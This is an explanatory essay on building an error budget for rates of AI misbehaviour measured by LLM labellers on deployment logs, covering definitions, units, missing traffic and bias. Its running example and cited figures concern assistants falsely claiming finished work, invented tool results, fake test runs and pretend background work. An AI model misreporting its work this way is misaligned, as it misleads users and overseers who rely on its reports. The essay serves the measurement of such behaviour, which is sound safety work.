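# An error budget for measuring model behaviour from LLM-labelled deployment data

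## What the measurement is and where errors enter

AI developers and outside researchers often want to know how frequently a language model does something undesirable in ordinary use, such as telling a user that it has finished a task when it has not. They cannot read millions of conversations, so they usually give a sample to a second language model, which marks each reply that shows the behaviour. They then count the marks and publish a rate, commonly per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies from the model). This process closely resembles a sample survey. Survey statisticians have been cataloguing the ways such estimates go wrong since the 1940s, and an error budget applies their catalogue to a single estimate. It is a table that lists each source of error, its likely size and direction, and how the analyst knows that size.

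*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 4.6 extremism labels per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and 0.8 for the earlier GPT-5.2. The extremism category covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. The sample was about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March, and a GPT-5 model with a fixed prompt labelled only the last assistant turn of each. The researchers wanted the figures mainly to check forecasts made without seeing them.

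Sampling and labelling could both make the 4.6 figure wrong. The sample leaves out business accounts, Temporary Chats, traffic from outside developers' software, the coding product Codex, all conversations with attached files, and all users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people who want extremist material prefer Temporary Chats, which seems at least possible, the figure is too low for ChatGPT as a whole. The labelling model may also mistake a history student's summary of propaganda for propaganda, or miss propaganda written in coded language. Williams and colleagues validated their labelling procedures but acknowledge that these "may be imperfect".

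Chance is another source of error, because the counts are small. A rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in 700,000 conversations is about 32 flagged turns, while GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000, from a sample of about 200,000, is roughly two. One more flagged turn for GPT-5.2 would have cut the apparent increase from nearly sixfold to between three- and fourfold. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the floor for its pre-release simulations at one occurrence in 200,000 messages, and GPT-5.2's rate is barely above that.

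### From traffic to a published rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its assistant deceives users about its own work, for instance by reporting the result of a test it never ran.

The target population is all the developer's traffic that the published rate should describe, here every assistant turn in one month. The eligible traffic is the part that the analyst is able and permitted to sample, in this case 80% of the total. The analyst draws 400,000 turns at random from the eligible traffic. Software then strips names and account details from each transcript, perhaps shortens long conversations, and converts the rest into a format that a model can process. The labeller, meaning the language model together with its prompt and settings, labels each turn as showing the behaviour or not. Changing the prompt therefore creates a new labeller even if the model stays the same.

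The labeller flags 600 of the 400,000 turns, which gives a flagged rate of 150 per 100,000. Before publication, the analyst may adjust this rate by reweighting the sample to match the mix of traffic or by correcting for the labeller's mistakes, but many analysts do neither. Williams and colleagues report raw observed frequencies as their production rates, so 4.6 is also a flagged rate.

The developer wants the true rate, which is the share of all traffic in the target population that the reference labelling procedure would label positive. The analyst treats reference labels as correct when checking the labeller, and they usually come from trained people following a written definition. The true rate therefore depends on that procedure, and the definition can be poor even if people apply it with perfect consistency.

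To get from 150 towards the true rate, the developer runs an audit, giving reference labels to a random sample of flagged and unflagged turns. People read 300 of the 600 flagged turns and confirm 180. They also read 4,000 of the 399,400 unflagged turns and find one that the labeller should have caught. Scaling both results up to the whole sample gives this table, with the bottom-left estimate rounded to 100:

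| | Positive by reference label | Negative by reference label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 399,300 | 399,400 |
| Total | 460 | 399,540 | 400,000 |

Three ratios from the table describe the labeller's performance:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive: 360 / 600, or 60%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeller flags: 360 / 460, or about 78%.
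- Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the labeller leaves unflagged: 399,300 / 399,540, or about 99.94%. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, about 0.06%.

The estimated true rate is 460 in 400,000, or 115 per 100,000. Of those 115 turns, the labeller caught 90 and missed 25.

Two in five flags are wrong despite a specificity of 99.94%, because negatives outnumber positives by almost 900 to one, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false flags. If the same labeller, with the same sensitivity and specificity, looked for a behaviour ten times rarer, it would flag about 36 real cases and still about 240 false ones, and precision would drop to 13%. Precision measured on one behaviour or product is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

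The estimate of 25 missed turns per 100,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single transcript. The overall estimate of 115 would have been 90 if the readers had found no such transcript, and 140 if they had found two. It also comes only from the eligible 80% of traffic, so it holds for the whole target population only if the other 20% has the same rate.

### Total survey error

Survey methodologists call their catalogue of error sources total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, trace it to the early history of sample surveys, when statisticians needed a way to think about how conditions in the field differ from those under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates.

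The framework divides errors into representation errors, which concern which people (or turns) end up in the data, and measurement errors, which concern what the data record about each of them. Groves, Fowler and colleagues (2009), in *Survey Methodology*, treat nearly every error as a gap between two neighbouring stages of a survey. For example, coverage error lies between the target population and the sampling frame (the list from which the sample is drawn), and sampling error lies between the frame and the sample. This approach suits labelled traffic well because the pipeline is already a series of stages, and an analyst can check what was lost or altered at each one.

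The framework also separates bias from variance. In Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, part of a textbook on social research in the digital age, Matthew Salganik explains the difference by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth. Variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The usual summary of the two is the mean squared error:

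mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the true rate is 115 per 100,000, the developer's flagged rate of 150 has a bias of 35 per 100,000. A count of 600 has a standard deviation of about 24.5, or 6.1 per 100,000. The mean squared error is therefore 35² + 6.1², or about 1,262, and its square root, 35.5, is a typical size for the error. Labelling ten times as many turns would reduce that figure only to 35.1, so nearly all the extra computing would be wasted. A 95% confidence interval that reflects only sampling error runs from about 138 to 162, which excludes the true rate. The audit-corrected estimate removes most of this bias but has more variance, because it depends heavily on that one missed turn.

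The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a guide for US statistical agencies, warns that a single source of error can contribute to both terms of the formula, and gives interviewers as its example. An LLM labeller also contributes to both. A prompt that defines deception too broadly raises every estimate, while a model that labels the same transcript differently from run to run adds scatter. How to combine such errors is left to the finished budget.

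No one should expect a complete budget. Groves and Lyberg concede that most surveys never do the work needed to estimate every component, and they see the framework's lasting value in survey design, where it helps balance costs against errors. In the *2011 Hansen Lecture*, Groves and Little likewise called the measurement of many components burdensome and lagging. But developers can repeat a measurement more easily than survey agencies can. Running a labeller twice on the same transcript takes only computation, whereas a second interview requires another visit, and the respondent may remember the first interview.

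### How far the analogy holds

The table below pairs each survey error with its counterpart in labelled traffic.

| Error | In a survey | In labelled traffic | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between construct and measure | The question misses the concept | The written definition misses what people mean by deception | Before sampling |
| Coverage error | The frame omits some people or lists them twice | Excluded products can never enter the sample | Traffic to eligible traffic |
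| Sampling error | Chance decides who is in the sample | Chance decides which turns are in the sample | Eligible traffic to sample |
| Nonresponse error | Selected people refuse or cannot be reached | A user withholds the data, or the labeller gives no usable answer | Eligibility and labelling |
| Measurement error | The answer differs from the truth | The label differs from the reference label | Labelling |
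| Processing error | Staff mistype, miscode or wrongly edit answers | Software cuts or alters the text, or mishandles labels and counts | Transcript preparation and counting |
| Adjustment error | The weights are wrong | The weights or the assumed sensitivity and specificity are wrong | Adjustment |

The analogy with surveys is weakest at the respondent, because a survey respondent hears a question and decides whether and how to answer, whereas no researcher asked the users in the log anything. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) faced the same difficulty in *TED-On*, which adapts total survey error to online traces such as tweets and page views. They kept the split between representation and measurement but declined to equate traces with responses, or users with respondents, because no researcher had prompted the traces. They see this as partly an advantage, since people who do not know they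 are being studied have no reason to change their behaviour for the researcher. But the researcher also has less control, and has to interpret text that people produced for other purposes without being able to ask a follow-up question. Sen and colleagues also warn against treating each trace as if it came from a different person. The developer's 600 flags might come from 600 users or from 40, and we cannot tell which from the count alone. Chat logs add another complication, because the object of study is the assistant's reply, and the user supplies the circumstances in which the model acted.

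Refusal also works differently in deployment data than in surveys. A survey respondent turns down a particular interview, whereas a chatbot user changes a privacy setting once, perhaps a year earlier, and withholds every conversation on every subject. Counting this as nonresponse makes clear that the user made a choice, and that people who make it may use the assistant differently from people who don't. An analyst could instead call it a coverage error, because those conversations never reached the frame.

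The labeller's role resembles a survey interviewer's, but a large survey employs many interviewers, whose quirks partly cancel. If the agency assigns respondents to them at random, it can also estimate the interviewers' effect by comparing their results. A single labeller handles all 400,000 turns, so any tendency it has affects the labels in the same direction and can't be detected from the spread of the data. Some of what would be variance in a survey therefore becomes bias, which is harder to see. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies total survey error to model evaluation by varying the labelling model and the prompt. His method measures how much the results change but doesn't determine which labeller is right. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*,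 a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, hold that total survey error still applies to work done with AI but needs adapting to models that vary from run to run and change without notice. Updating the labeller between two monthly measurements is rather like replacing all the interviewers between two rounds of a survey.

The labeller classifies words that already exist, so in that respect it is more like a survey's coders than its interviewers. Survey practice counts coding mistakes as processing error, as the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology did in 2001 and as Rothschild and colleagues do for language models that code open-ended answers. For labelled traffic, it makes more sense to count a wrong label as measurement error, because the label is the measurement and there is no earlier answer for it to distort. Processing error then covers what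 happens to the text before labelling and to the labels and counts afterwards. Coding mistakes therefore appear in a different row in such a budget than in a statistical agency's quality report.

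## Defining the behaviour, the unit and the population

Before counting anything, the developer has to decide what counts as deceiving a user, which unit to count, and which traffic and dates the rate will describe. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on auditing AI systems, describes these decisions more formally as fixing the concept, the kind of item that gets a label, the population, and the quantity to estimate. A poor choice leads to what survey methodologists call specification error, in which the written measure differs from the concept that readers of the result have in mind. Construct validity is the degree to which the two match.

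### Writing the definition

"Deception" is too broad a word to hand to a labeller. Williams and colleagues report no overall rate for it and use narrower categories, four of which concern what the assistant tells users about its own work. Their rates for GPT-5.4 were:

| Category | What the assistant does | Flagged turns per 100,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 |
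| Lying About Tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents results from a tool | 206.8 |
| Calculator Hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search | 35.2 |
| Claims Background Work | Tells the user that it is working in the background when it is not | 8.3 |

A developer who counted only background work would publish a rate of 8, while one who merged all four categories would publish a rate between 259 and 509, depending on how many turns fall into more than one category.

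Even a narrow category has borderline cases. An assistant may run half the tests and report that "the tests pass", or it may misread a log. The definition should settle such cases in advance, with examples, or the labeller will settle them in ways nobody chose. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI traced one evaluation score to requests to translate disallowed text, and such requests do not violate its policies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) lists useful exclusions from deception, including ordinary factual errors, deceptive plans that the model considered and dropped, and contradictions that a typo could explain.

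Fogliato and colleagues count a misleading statement only if it is material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. They judge statements against a fixed body of evidence, such as documents and tool outputs, and tell the labeller to ignore its own knowledge. A clear and specific hedge can prevent a statement from counting, but a misleading statement still counts if it is corrected later.

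The definition should also fix how much evidence a flag requires. Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the same 120 simulated conversations under a loose standard (flag on any plausible evidence) and a strict one (flag only on unambiguous evidence). About 80% of conversations passed under the loose standard and more than 90% under the strict one, so the failure rate fell by roughly half or more. Five repeat runs under the baseline standard stayed between 81% and 83%, so changing a few words about evidence affected the pass rate much more than run-to-run noise did. The study used conversations designed to provoke deception, so its rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic.

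### Why later correction cannot repair the definition

Halterman and Keith (2026) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that an incomplete definition biases an estimate, and that neither a more accurate labeller nor a later statistical correction removes the bias. Their example is counting protests in news reports. One established codebook (the written instructions for labelling) includes riots, while another excludes events whose participants are violent. Angry youths smashing shop windows therefore count as a protest under the first codebook but not the second, and both labels are correct. Human coders would probably notice the problem in a pilot round and ask about it, but a language model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels with no indication that the definition is incomplete.

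Halterman and Keith demonstrate the bias with 10,000 simulated events, using no real text or language model. Peaceful protests raise an outcome by 1 point and violent events lower it by 5. The analyst wants the effect of peaceful protest, but the incomplete codebook omits violence, so experts using it label violent events as protests too. The simulated labeller errs in up to 20% of cases, the experts apply their codebook perfectly to 1,000 events, and a correction method combines the two sets of labels. Over 250 repetitions, estimates based on the complete codebook were unbiased and varied less as the labeller improved, while those based on the incomplete codebook were biased even when the labeller made no errors.

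For a simple rate, a little algebra confirms the claim. A correction of this kind subtracts the labeller's average error, as the audit measures it:

corrected rate = flagged rate in the full sample − (flagged rate in the audit − positive rate in the audit)

If the audit is a simple random sample, the two flagged rates are equal on average and cancel, leaving the rate at which human readers find positives under their own instructions. Improving the labeller can therefore only reduce scatter. In the simulation, about 14.4% of events are peaceful protests and 5% are violent. Readers with the incomplete codebook would count both, so the correction would return 19.4% however good the labeller was.

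The paper's regression results are harder to reproduce. With the stated effect of −5, the average outcome for events labelled "protest" under the incomplete codebook would be (14.4 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 19.4, or about −0.55 relative to other events, but the paper's plots show only positive estimates. An effect of −0.5 would give about 0.61, which fits the plots, so the −5 may be a misprint, though the bias is substantial with either value.

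How much this matters depends on how common the neglected cases are, and in a rate, cases wrongly included can offset cases wrongly left out. The argument also assumes that each text has one correct label under a full codebook, which is doubtful for some behaviours. The human readers need the complete definition most. Halterman and Keith include an appendix case in which experts have the right concept in mind and only the labeller has poor instructions, and a table there marks the corrected estimate as unbiased. They still advise against this, because labels based on an unwritten concept are not reliably repeatable. Giving the labeller the full definition and the readers an incomplete one is worse, because the correction then adds bias to labels that may have been fine.

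Suppose the developer means to exclude wrong conclusions drawn from work the assistant actually did, but never writes this down, and a third of the positives are of that kind. The rate the developer intends to measure is then about 77 per 100,000. The audit still gives 115, and nothing in the audit table would show the discrepancy.

Halterman and Keith propose testing a codebook's completeness by checking whether experts agree that it covers everything relevant, and whether two experts working separately assign nearly identical labels. The second test would miss the fault in their simulation, where every expert labels every violent event a protest. Showing borderline transcripts to the people who will use the rate is probably more useful. The developer can also relabel a sample under a second defensible definition and enter the difference in the error budget. Extra detail helps only up to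 a point, though, because language models can struggle with long instructions.

### Behaviours defined by intent

Definitions of deception typically refer to what the deceiver has in mind. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, describes it as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. To apply this definition, a labeller has to judge what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such judgements are difficult at best, and that for current models the facts may not settle them. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.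 One way to find out is to watch what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical.

An assistant that says it ran a test when it didn't could be misleading the user on purpose, or it could be producing a sentence that usually ends a coding reply. Deployment data contain only the original conversation, so researchers would have to rerun it under changed conditions to tell which, for instance with a user who says they will check the logs.

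The model's written reasoning sometimes helps identify deception. Williams and colleagues' Fabricated Facts category requires the reasoning to indicate that the information is untrue, and GPT-5.4's rate in that category was 322.3 per 100,000. But a model would get a lower rate if its reasoning stopped indicating this, even if it told users the same things. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on reasoning that openly reveals intent.

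Fogliato and colleagues leave intent out of their definition because a transcript alone cannot establish it. Under their rubric, "I ran the code and the tests passed" counts if the transcript shows no code execution. The same sentence might not count under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive*, which requires more evidence than a contradiction. A definition based on what the transcript shows seems clearly better for a rate that comes from logs. But it counts mistakes as well as lies, so the developer should tell readers that the rate does not measure intentional lying, and should investigate intent separately in the confirmed cases.

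### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose one week of data contains 100,000 assistant turns from 20,000 conversations with 4,000 users. Of these turns, 115 are deceptive, matching the estimated true rate in the running example. The table shows two ways those 115 turns could be distributed.

| Distribution of the 115 turns | Share of turns | Share of conversations | Share of users that week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
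| Each in a different conversation with a different user | 0.115% | 0.58% | 2.9% |
| In 46 conversations with 23 users | 0.115% | 0.23% | 0.58% |

The same number of events can therefore give a rate of 0.115% or one 25 times higher. Per-user rates also depend on the length of the period. If the same 4,000 people used the product for four weeks and 23 were affected each week, the 0.58% in the bottom row would not change if they were the same 23 users every week, but it would rise to 2.3% if no user was affected in more than one week.

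OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives real figures in both units. The figures cover signs of distress or attachment in users, not misbehaviour by the model, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
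| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A journalist could accurately report the first row as one user in 1,400 or as one message in 10,000. The ratio of seven between them is itself rough, because 0.01% could be a rounded form of anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which allows a ratio from about 4 to 15. The suicide figures do not quite match each other. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. Converting one unit to the other requires the average number of messages per user:

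flagged messages per flagged user = message rate × average messages per user ÷ user rate

If the average were 35 messages a week, each user in the first row would have sent about five flagged messages. OpenAI did not give the average in its announcement or specify whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's replies. Including them would roughly double the denominator.

The unit also limits what a labeller can detect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that become clear only over several messages or when someone reads two separate conversations together. A false claim about a test usually appears in one turn, so labelling turns works well for the running example, as long as the labeller can read the earlier turns.

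Larger units, however, accumulate more false flags. With the example's false-positive rate of 0.06% per turn, about 1.2% of entirely honest 20-turn conversations would contain at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The developer also cannot switch units after sampling. A random sample of single turns is enough to estimate a rate per turn, but estimating the share of conversations or users requires labelling whole conversations or a user's whole week.

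### The denominator, the product and the dates

Most turns give an assistant no occasion to misreport its work. Suppose only one turn in ten contains a claim about work done. The 460 estimated positives in the running example are then 0.115% of all 400,000 turns, but 1.15% of the 40,000 turns with such a claim. The first rate measures how often users encounter the behaviour, and the second how often the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. If users shifted towards coding and the share of turns with claims doubled, the first rate would double to 0.23% even if the second stayed at 1.15%.

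Fogliato and colleagues apply each criterion only where the conversation created an opportunity to satisfy or violate it. For example, their criterion for false claims about tool execution doesn't apply if the system never called a tool. Copying that rule would be a mistake here because it would exclude turns in which the assistant invents a test run without calling any tool. Their rubric covers these under a separate criterion, false self-presentation. Counting only opportunities in the denominator also requires labelling where they occur, which introduces more errors.

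Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of rate. OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the rate of inadequate responses in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. If such conversations had doubled as a share of traffic in the meantime, inadequate responses per 100,000 messages would have fallen by only 30%.

The specification should also include the product and the dates. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January, several weeks before their GPT-5.4 sample. In their weekly rates for earlier models, the median variation within a single model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without dates, even when the model is named.

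### A specification for the running example

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The assistant states or clearly implies that it carried out an action or obtained a result, and the record contradicts this or shows no such action. Intent is irrelevant. |
| Materiality | Correcting the statement would plausibly change what the user relies on or does next. |
| Counts | Reporting a test that never ran; reporting that all tests passed when the log shows two failures; claiming to have read a file after opening only its first page. |
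| Does not count | A wrong conclusion from work that the assistant did and reported correctly; a stated plan to run a test; fiction or quotation; a claim to have "double-checked" something mentally, which would leave no record. |
| Later corrections | The turn with the false claim still counts. The turn that corrects it does not. |
| Evidence | The conversation up to and including the turn, with all tool calls and outputs. Doubtful cases are negative. |
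| Unit | One assistant turn. |
| Denominator | All assistant turns, with or without a claim about work. |
| Target population | All turns on all the developer's products, including the 20% that the analyst may not sample. |
| Dates | 1 to 30 September 2026, by the time of the assistant's reply in UTC. |
| Quantity to estimate | The true rate per 100,000 turns. |

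## Conversations that are missing from the data

The estimate of 115 per 100,000 describes only the 80% of turns that the analyst can sample. A larger sample or a better labeller would not help, because neither adds any of the missing turns.

Some of those turns are missing because of coverage error, such as turns from business customers whose contracts forbid analysis or from a coding tool that keeps its logs elsewhere. Others are missing because of nonresponse error, which includes opted-out, deleted and temporary chats, and turns for which the labeller refused to answer or returned output that the software couldn't read. The bias is calculated the same way in every case, but the developer's options differ. It can renegotiate a contract or connect another set of logs, but it has to respect an opt-out. If labelling failed, it can try again to label the turn at any time because it still has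 the transcript.

### What published studies leave out

Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the filtered ChatGPT traffic they analysed. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT filtered its data in a similar way, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with Anthropic, covers 249,834 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude.

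Researchers without access to company logs depend on chats that users agreed to release. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks for AI failures in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for consent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) relies partly on transcripts that users of companion chatbots donated.

| Study | Starting data | Left out |
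|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT traffic, August 2025 to March 2026 | Users who withhold their data from model improvement; Temporary Chats; employees; Enterprise accounts; traffic from outside developers' software (API traffic); Codex; conversations with attached files; all models except the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 |
| OpenAI's 2025 usage study, as reported by The Decoder | ChatGPT messages | Business, Enterprise, Education and API traffic; logged-out users; deleted or banned accounts; under-18s; users who opted out of training |
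| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | Consumer traffic on the Claude.ai website | Fewer than 5% of conversations, which broke Anthropic's usage policies |
| *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* | 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts | Languages other than English; immediate refusals; chats tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable |
| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | 553 donated transcripts | Role-play unconnected to the user's real identity; very short transcripts (145 transcripts remained) |

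Many of these choices make sense for the study in question, but several are a problem for measuring a misbehaviour rate because they remove traffic in which the behaviour is probably most common. Users who attach a file usually want the assistant to read it, and it can falsely claim to have done so. Codex users often ask for test runs, which the assistant can also falsely claim to have done. Williams and colleagues sampled neither group, so their rate of 259.1 per 100,000 for Misrepresenting Work Completion could well be too low for OpenAI's products as a whole. Leaving out banned accounts probably matters less for that category than for a rate of help with extremism.

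Readers can't judge the effect of an exclusion without knowing how much traffic it removes. Williams and colleagues list their exclusions without sizes, and developers don't seem to publish the share of traffic that comes from opted-out users. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, did disclose a share for one of its sources. Its sample of a million API transcripts came from a channel carrying roughly half of all API traffic, according to The Decoder.

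### The size of the bias

Let m be the share of the target population that is missing. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the included and missing traffic:

overall rate = (1 − m) × included rate + m × missing rate

Subtracting this from the included rate, which is what the analyst publishes, gives the bias:

bias = included rate − overall rate = m × (included rate − missing rate)

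A positive bias means that the published rate is too high. The bias is zero if nothing is missing or if the missing traffic has the same rate as the rest. In the running example m is 0.2 and the included rate is 115, which gives these results per 100,000 turns:

| Missing rate relative to included rate | Missing rate | Overall rate | Bias of the published 115 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 0 | 92 | +23 |
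| Half | 57.5 | 103.5 | +11.5 |
| Equal | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Three times | 345 | 161 | −46 |
| Ten times | 1,150 | 322 | −207 |

The missing conversations could make the published rate too low by far more than they could make it too high. If the assistant never deceived anyone in them, the published rate would be 23% too high. For the overall rate to be double the published one, the rate in the missing conversations would have to be six times the rate in the included ones.

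A small exclusion can bias the estimated rate as much as a large one. Suppose the developer excluded only the 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies, and the behaviour was ten times as common in those as in the rest. The overall rate would be 167, slightly more than with 20% missing at three times the included rate. Exclusions can also offset each other. If 12% of all turns came from an excluded coding product with three times the included rate, and 8% came from opted-out users with half the included rate, the overall rate would be 138.

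### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who refuses to assume anything about the missing turns can still bound the rate, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for incomplete data. The lower bound treats every missing turn as negative and the upper bound treats every one as positive:

lower bound = (1 − m) × included rate

upper bound = (1 − m) × included rate + m

For the running example, the bounds are 92 and 20,092 per 100,000, or 0.09% and 20.09%. Whatever the rate, the interval is as wide as the missing share, here 20 percentage points. For a behaviour found in half of the eligible turns, the same calculation gives 40% to 60%, which many readers could use. For the rare behaviour, the upper bound is 218 times the lower one and assumes that the assistant deceives users in every excluded turn, which nobody believes.

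Knowing more about the missing traffic can narrow the interval. The specification counts a turn only if it contains a claim about work done. If the developer knew that at most one missing turn in ten contained such a claim, the upper bound would fall to 92 + 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,092. That is still 23 times the lower bound, so a useful range requires an assumption about how much the rate in the missing traffic can differ from the rate in the included traffic.

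### How different missing conversations might be

Public datasets offer some evidence, because people entered them by different routes. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages as toxic, compared with published figures of 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from a free site for trying out models, and 6.05% for WildChat. For the models' replies, the rates were 3.2%, 4.12% and 5.18%, in the same order. Yan and colleagues call their user rate considerably lower than both of the others, which is true for WildChat, but the difference from LMSYS-Chat-1M is only about 0.2 percentage points. The datasets also differ in period and model, so selection explains only part of the gaps.

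*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) found a larger spread when it applied one set of topic labels to three collections. Adult or illicit content appeared in 1.8% of conversations from ShareGPT (a site where people post their chats), 4.6% from WildChat and 10.4% from LMSYS. People probably prefer not to post such chats. The highest rate is almost six times the lowest, but these rates measure what users discussed, not how the model behaved. When OpenAI used WildChat to predict rates of misbehaviour, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the rates in its own production traffic.

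Outside researchers have started pooling existing collections of conversations to check what companies publish. Researchers interviewed in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* say companies release only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, leads the AI Observatory with Shayne Longpre, formerly of the MIT Media Lab. The project, published in August 2026, combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The conversations contain 85,633 exchanges between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

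The Observatory reportedly found that a filter from Anthropic's research would drop about 48% of these conversations. Anthropic used the filter to remove unrelated chats from a study of work, so the figure doesn't show that the study's findings about work were wrong. But a reader who treated the filtered data as a picture of all use could miss that share of the conversations. If an analyst reused such a filter to measure a misbehaviour rate, m would be 0.48. If the rate in the missing conversations were three times the rate in the included ones, the running example's 115 would rise to 225.

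The pooled data don't reflect the true mix of traffic either. They overrepresent people who join research projects or use free research sites, and the weight of each group depends on which datasets happened to exist. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users consented twice and were probably more technically literate than most, while Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes public datasets as skewed towards casual use. Later filtering skews the data further. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, the public version of a later WildChat collection holds about 3.2 million of the original 4.8 million conversations after a toxicity filter. A rate of toxic replies measured on that version would be badly biased. Using only the users' messages, a classifier in the same paper could tell pairs of datasets apart in 63% to 97% of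 cases, where guessing would give 50%.

The developer might assume that the rate in the missing conversations is between half and three times the rate in the included ones. The error budget would then show a bias from +11.5 to −46 per 100,000, with "assumed" in the column for how the size is known. If the missing 20% includes a coding product, the threefold rate deserves more thought than the half rate.

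### Why a large sample does not help

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, rewrote the error of an incomplete dataset as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the data, with both coded as 1 or 0 for a behaviour that is either present or absent. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any dataset. It follows from the covariance between inclusion and outcome, which equals f × (included rate − overall rate). Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, gives ρ, and solving for the difference between the rates gives Meng's formula. The formula describes the same bias as m × (included rate − missing rate),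 since m is 1 − f.

In Meng's version, random sampling keeps the correlation ρ close to zero, at around one divided by the square root of the population size. When people select themselves into the sample, ρ can be much larger, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce it. Meng calculated that with ρ at only 0.005, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of American voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

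*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three surveys of Covid vaccination among American adults against official records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. Both had tiny margins of error. An Axios–Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people a week, recruited with much more care, gave reliable estimates. The paper showed that an estimate from 250,000 responses could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people.

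The correlation behind that failure was small. The Facebook survey reached about one American adult in 1,000 each week, so √((1 − f) / f) was about 32. With σ close to 0.5, an error of 17 points requires a ρ of only about 0.01.

A developer is in a better position than a pollster because it can sample from 80% of its traffic. With f at 0.8, the middle term is 0.5. If the missing rate is half the included rate, ρ is about 0.007, and if it is three times as high, ρ is about −0.023. Both correlations are small because a rare behaviour can't produce large ones. With an overall rate of 103.5 per 100,000, ρ would reach only −0.064 even if every deceptive turn were in the missing traffic, so a correlation of 0.02 is not trivial here.

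If the rate is three times as high in the missing traffic, the developer's 400,000 labelled turns give an error of 46 per 100,000, which is what one would typically get from about 7,600 perfectly labelled turns drawn at random from all traffic. That smaller sample would contain about 12 deceptive turns. Outside researchers are worse off still, because a million donated conversations out of a billion would bring the middle term back to about 32.

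### When the labeller gives no answer

Labellers fail for reasons that are often connected with the behaviour. A model may refuse to process extremist or sexual text, which is exactly what a rate of such content should count. It may also run out of room on long transcripts, and those tend to be the ones with many tool calls and so many chances to misreport them. (Shortening a transcript to make it fit causes processing error instead.)

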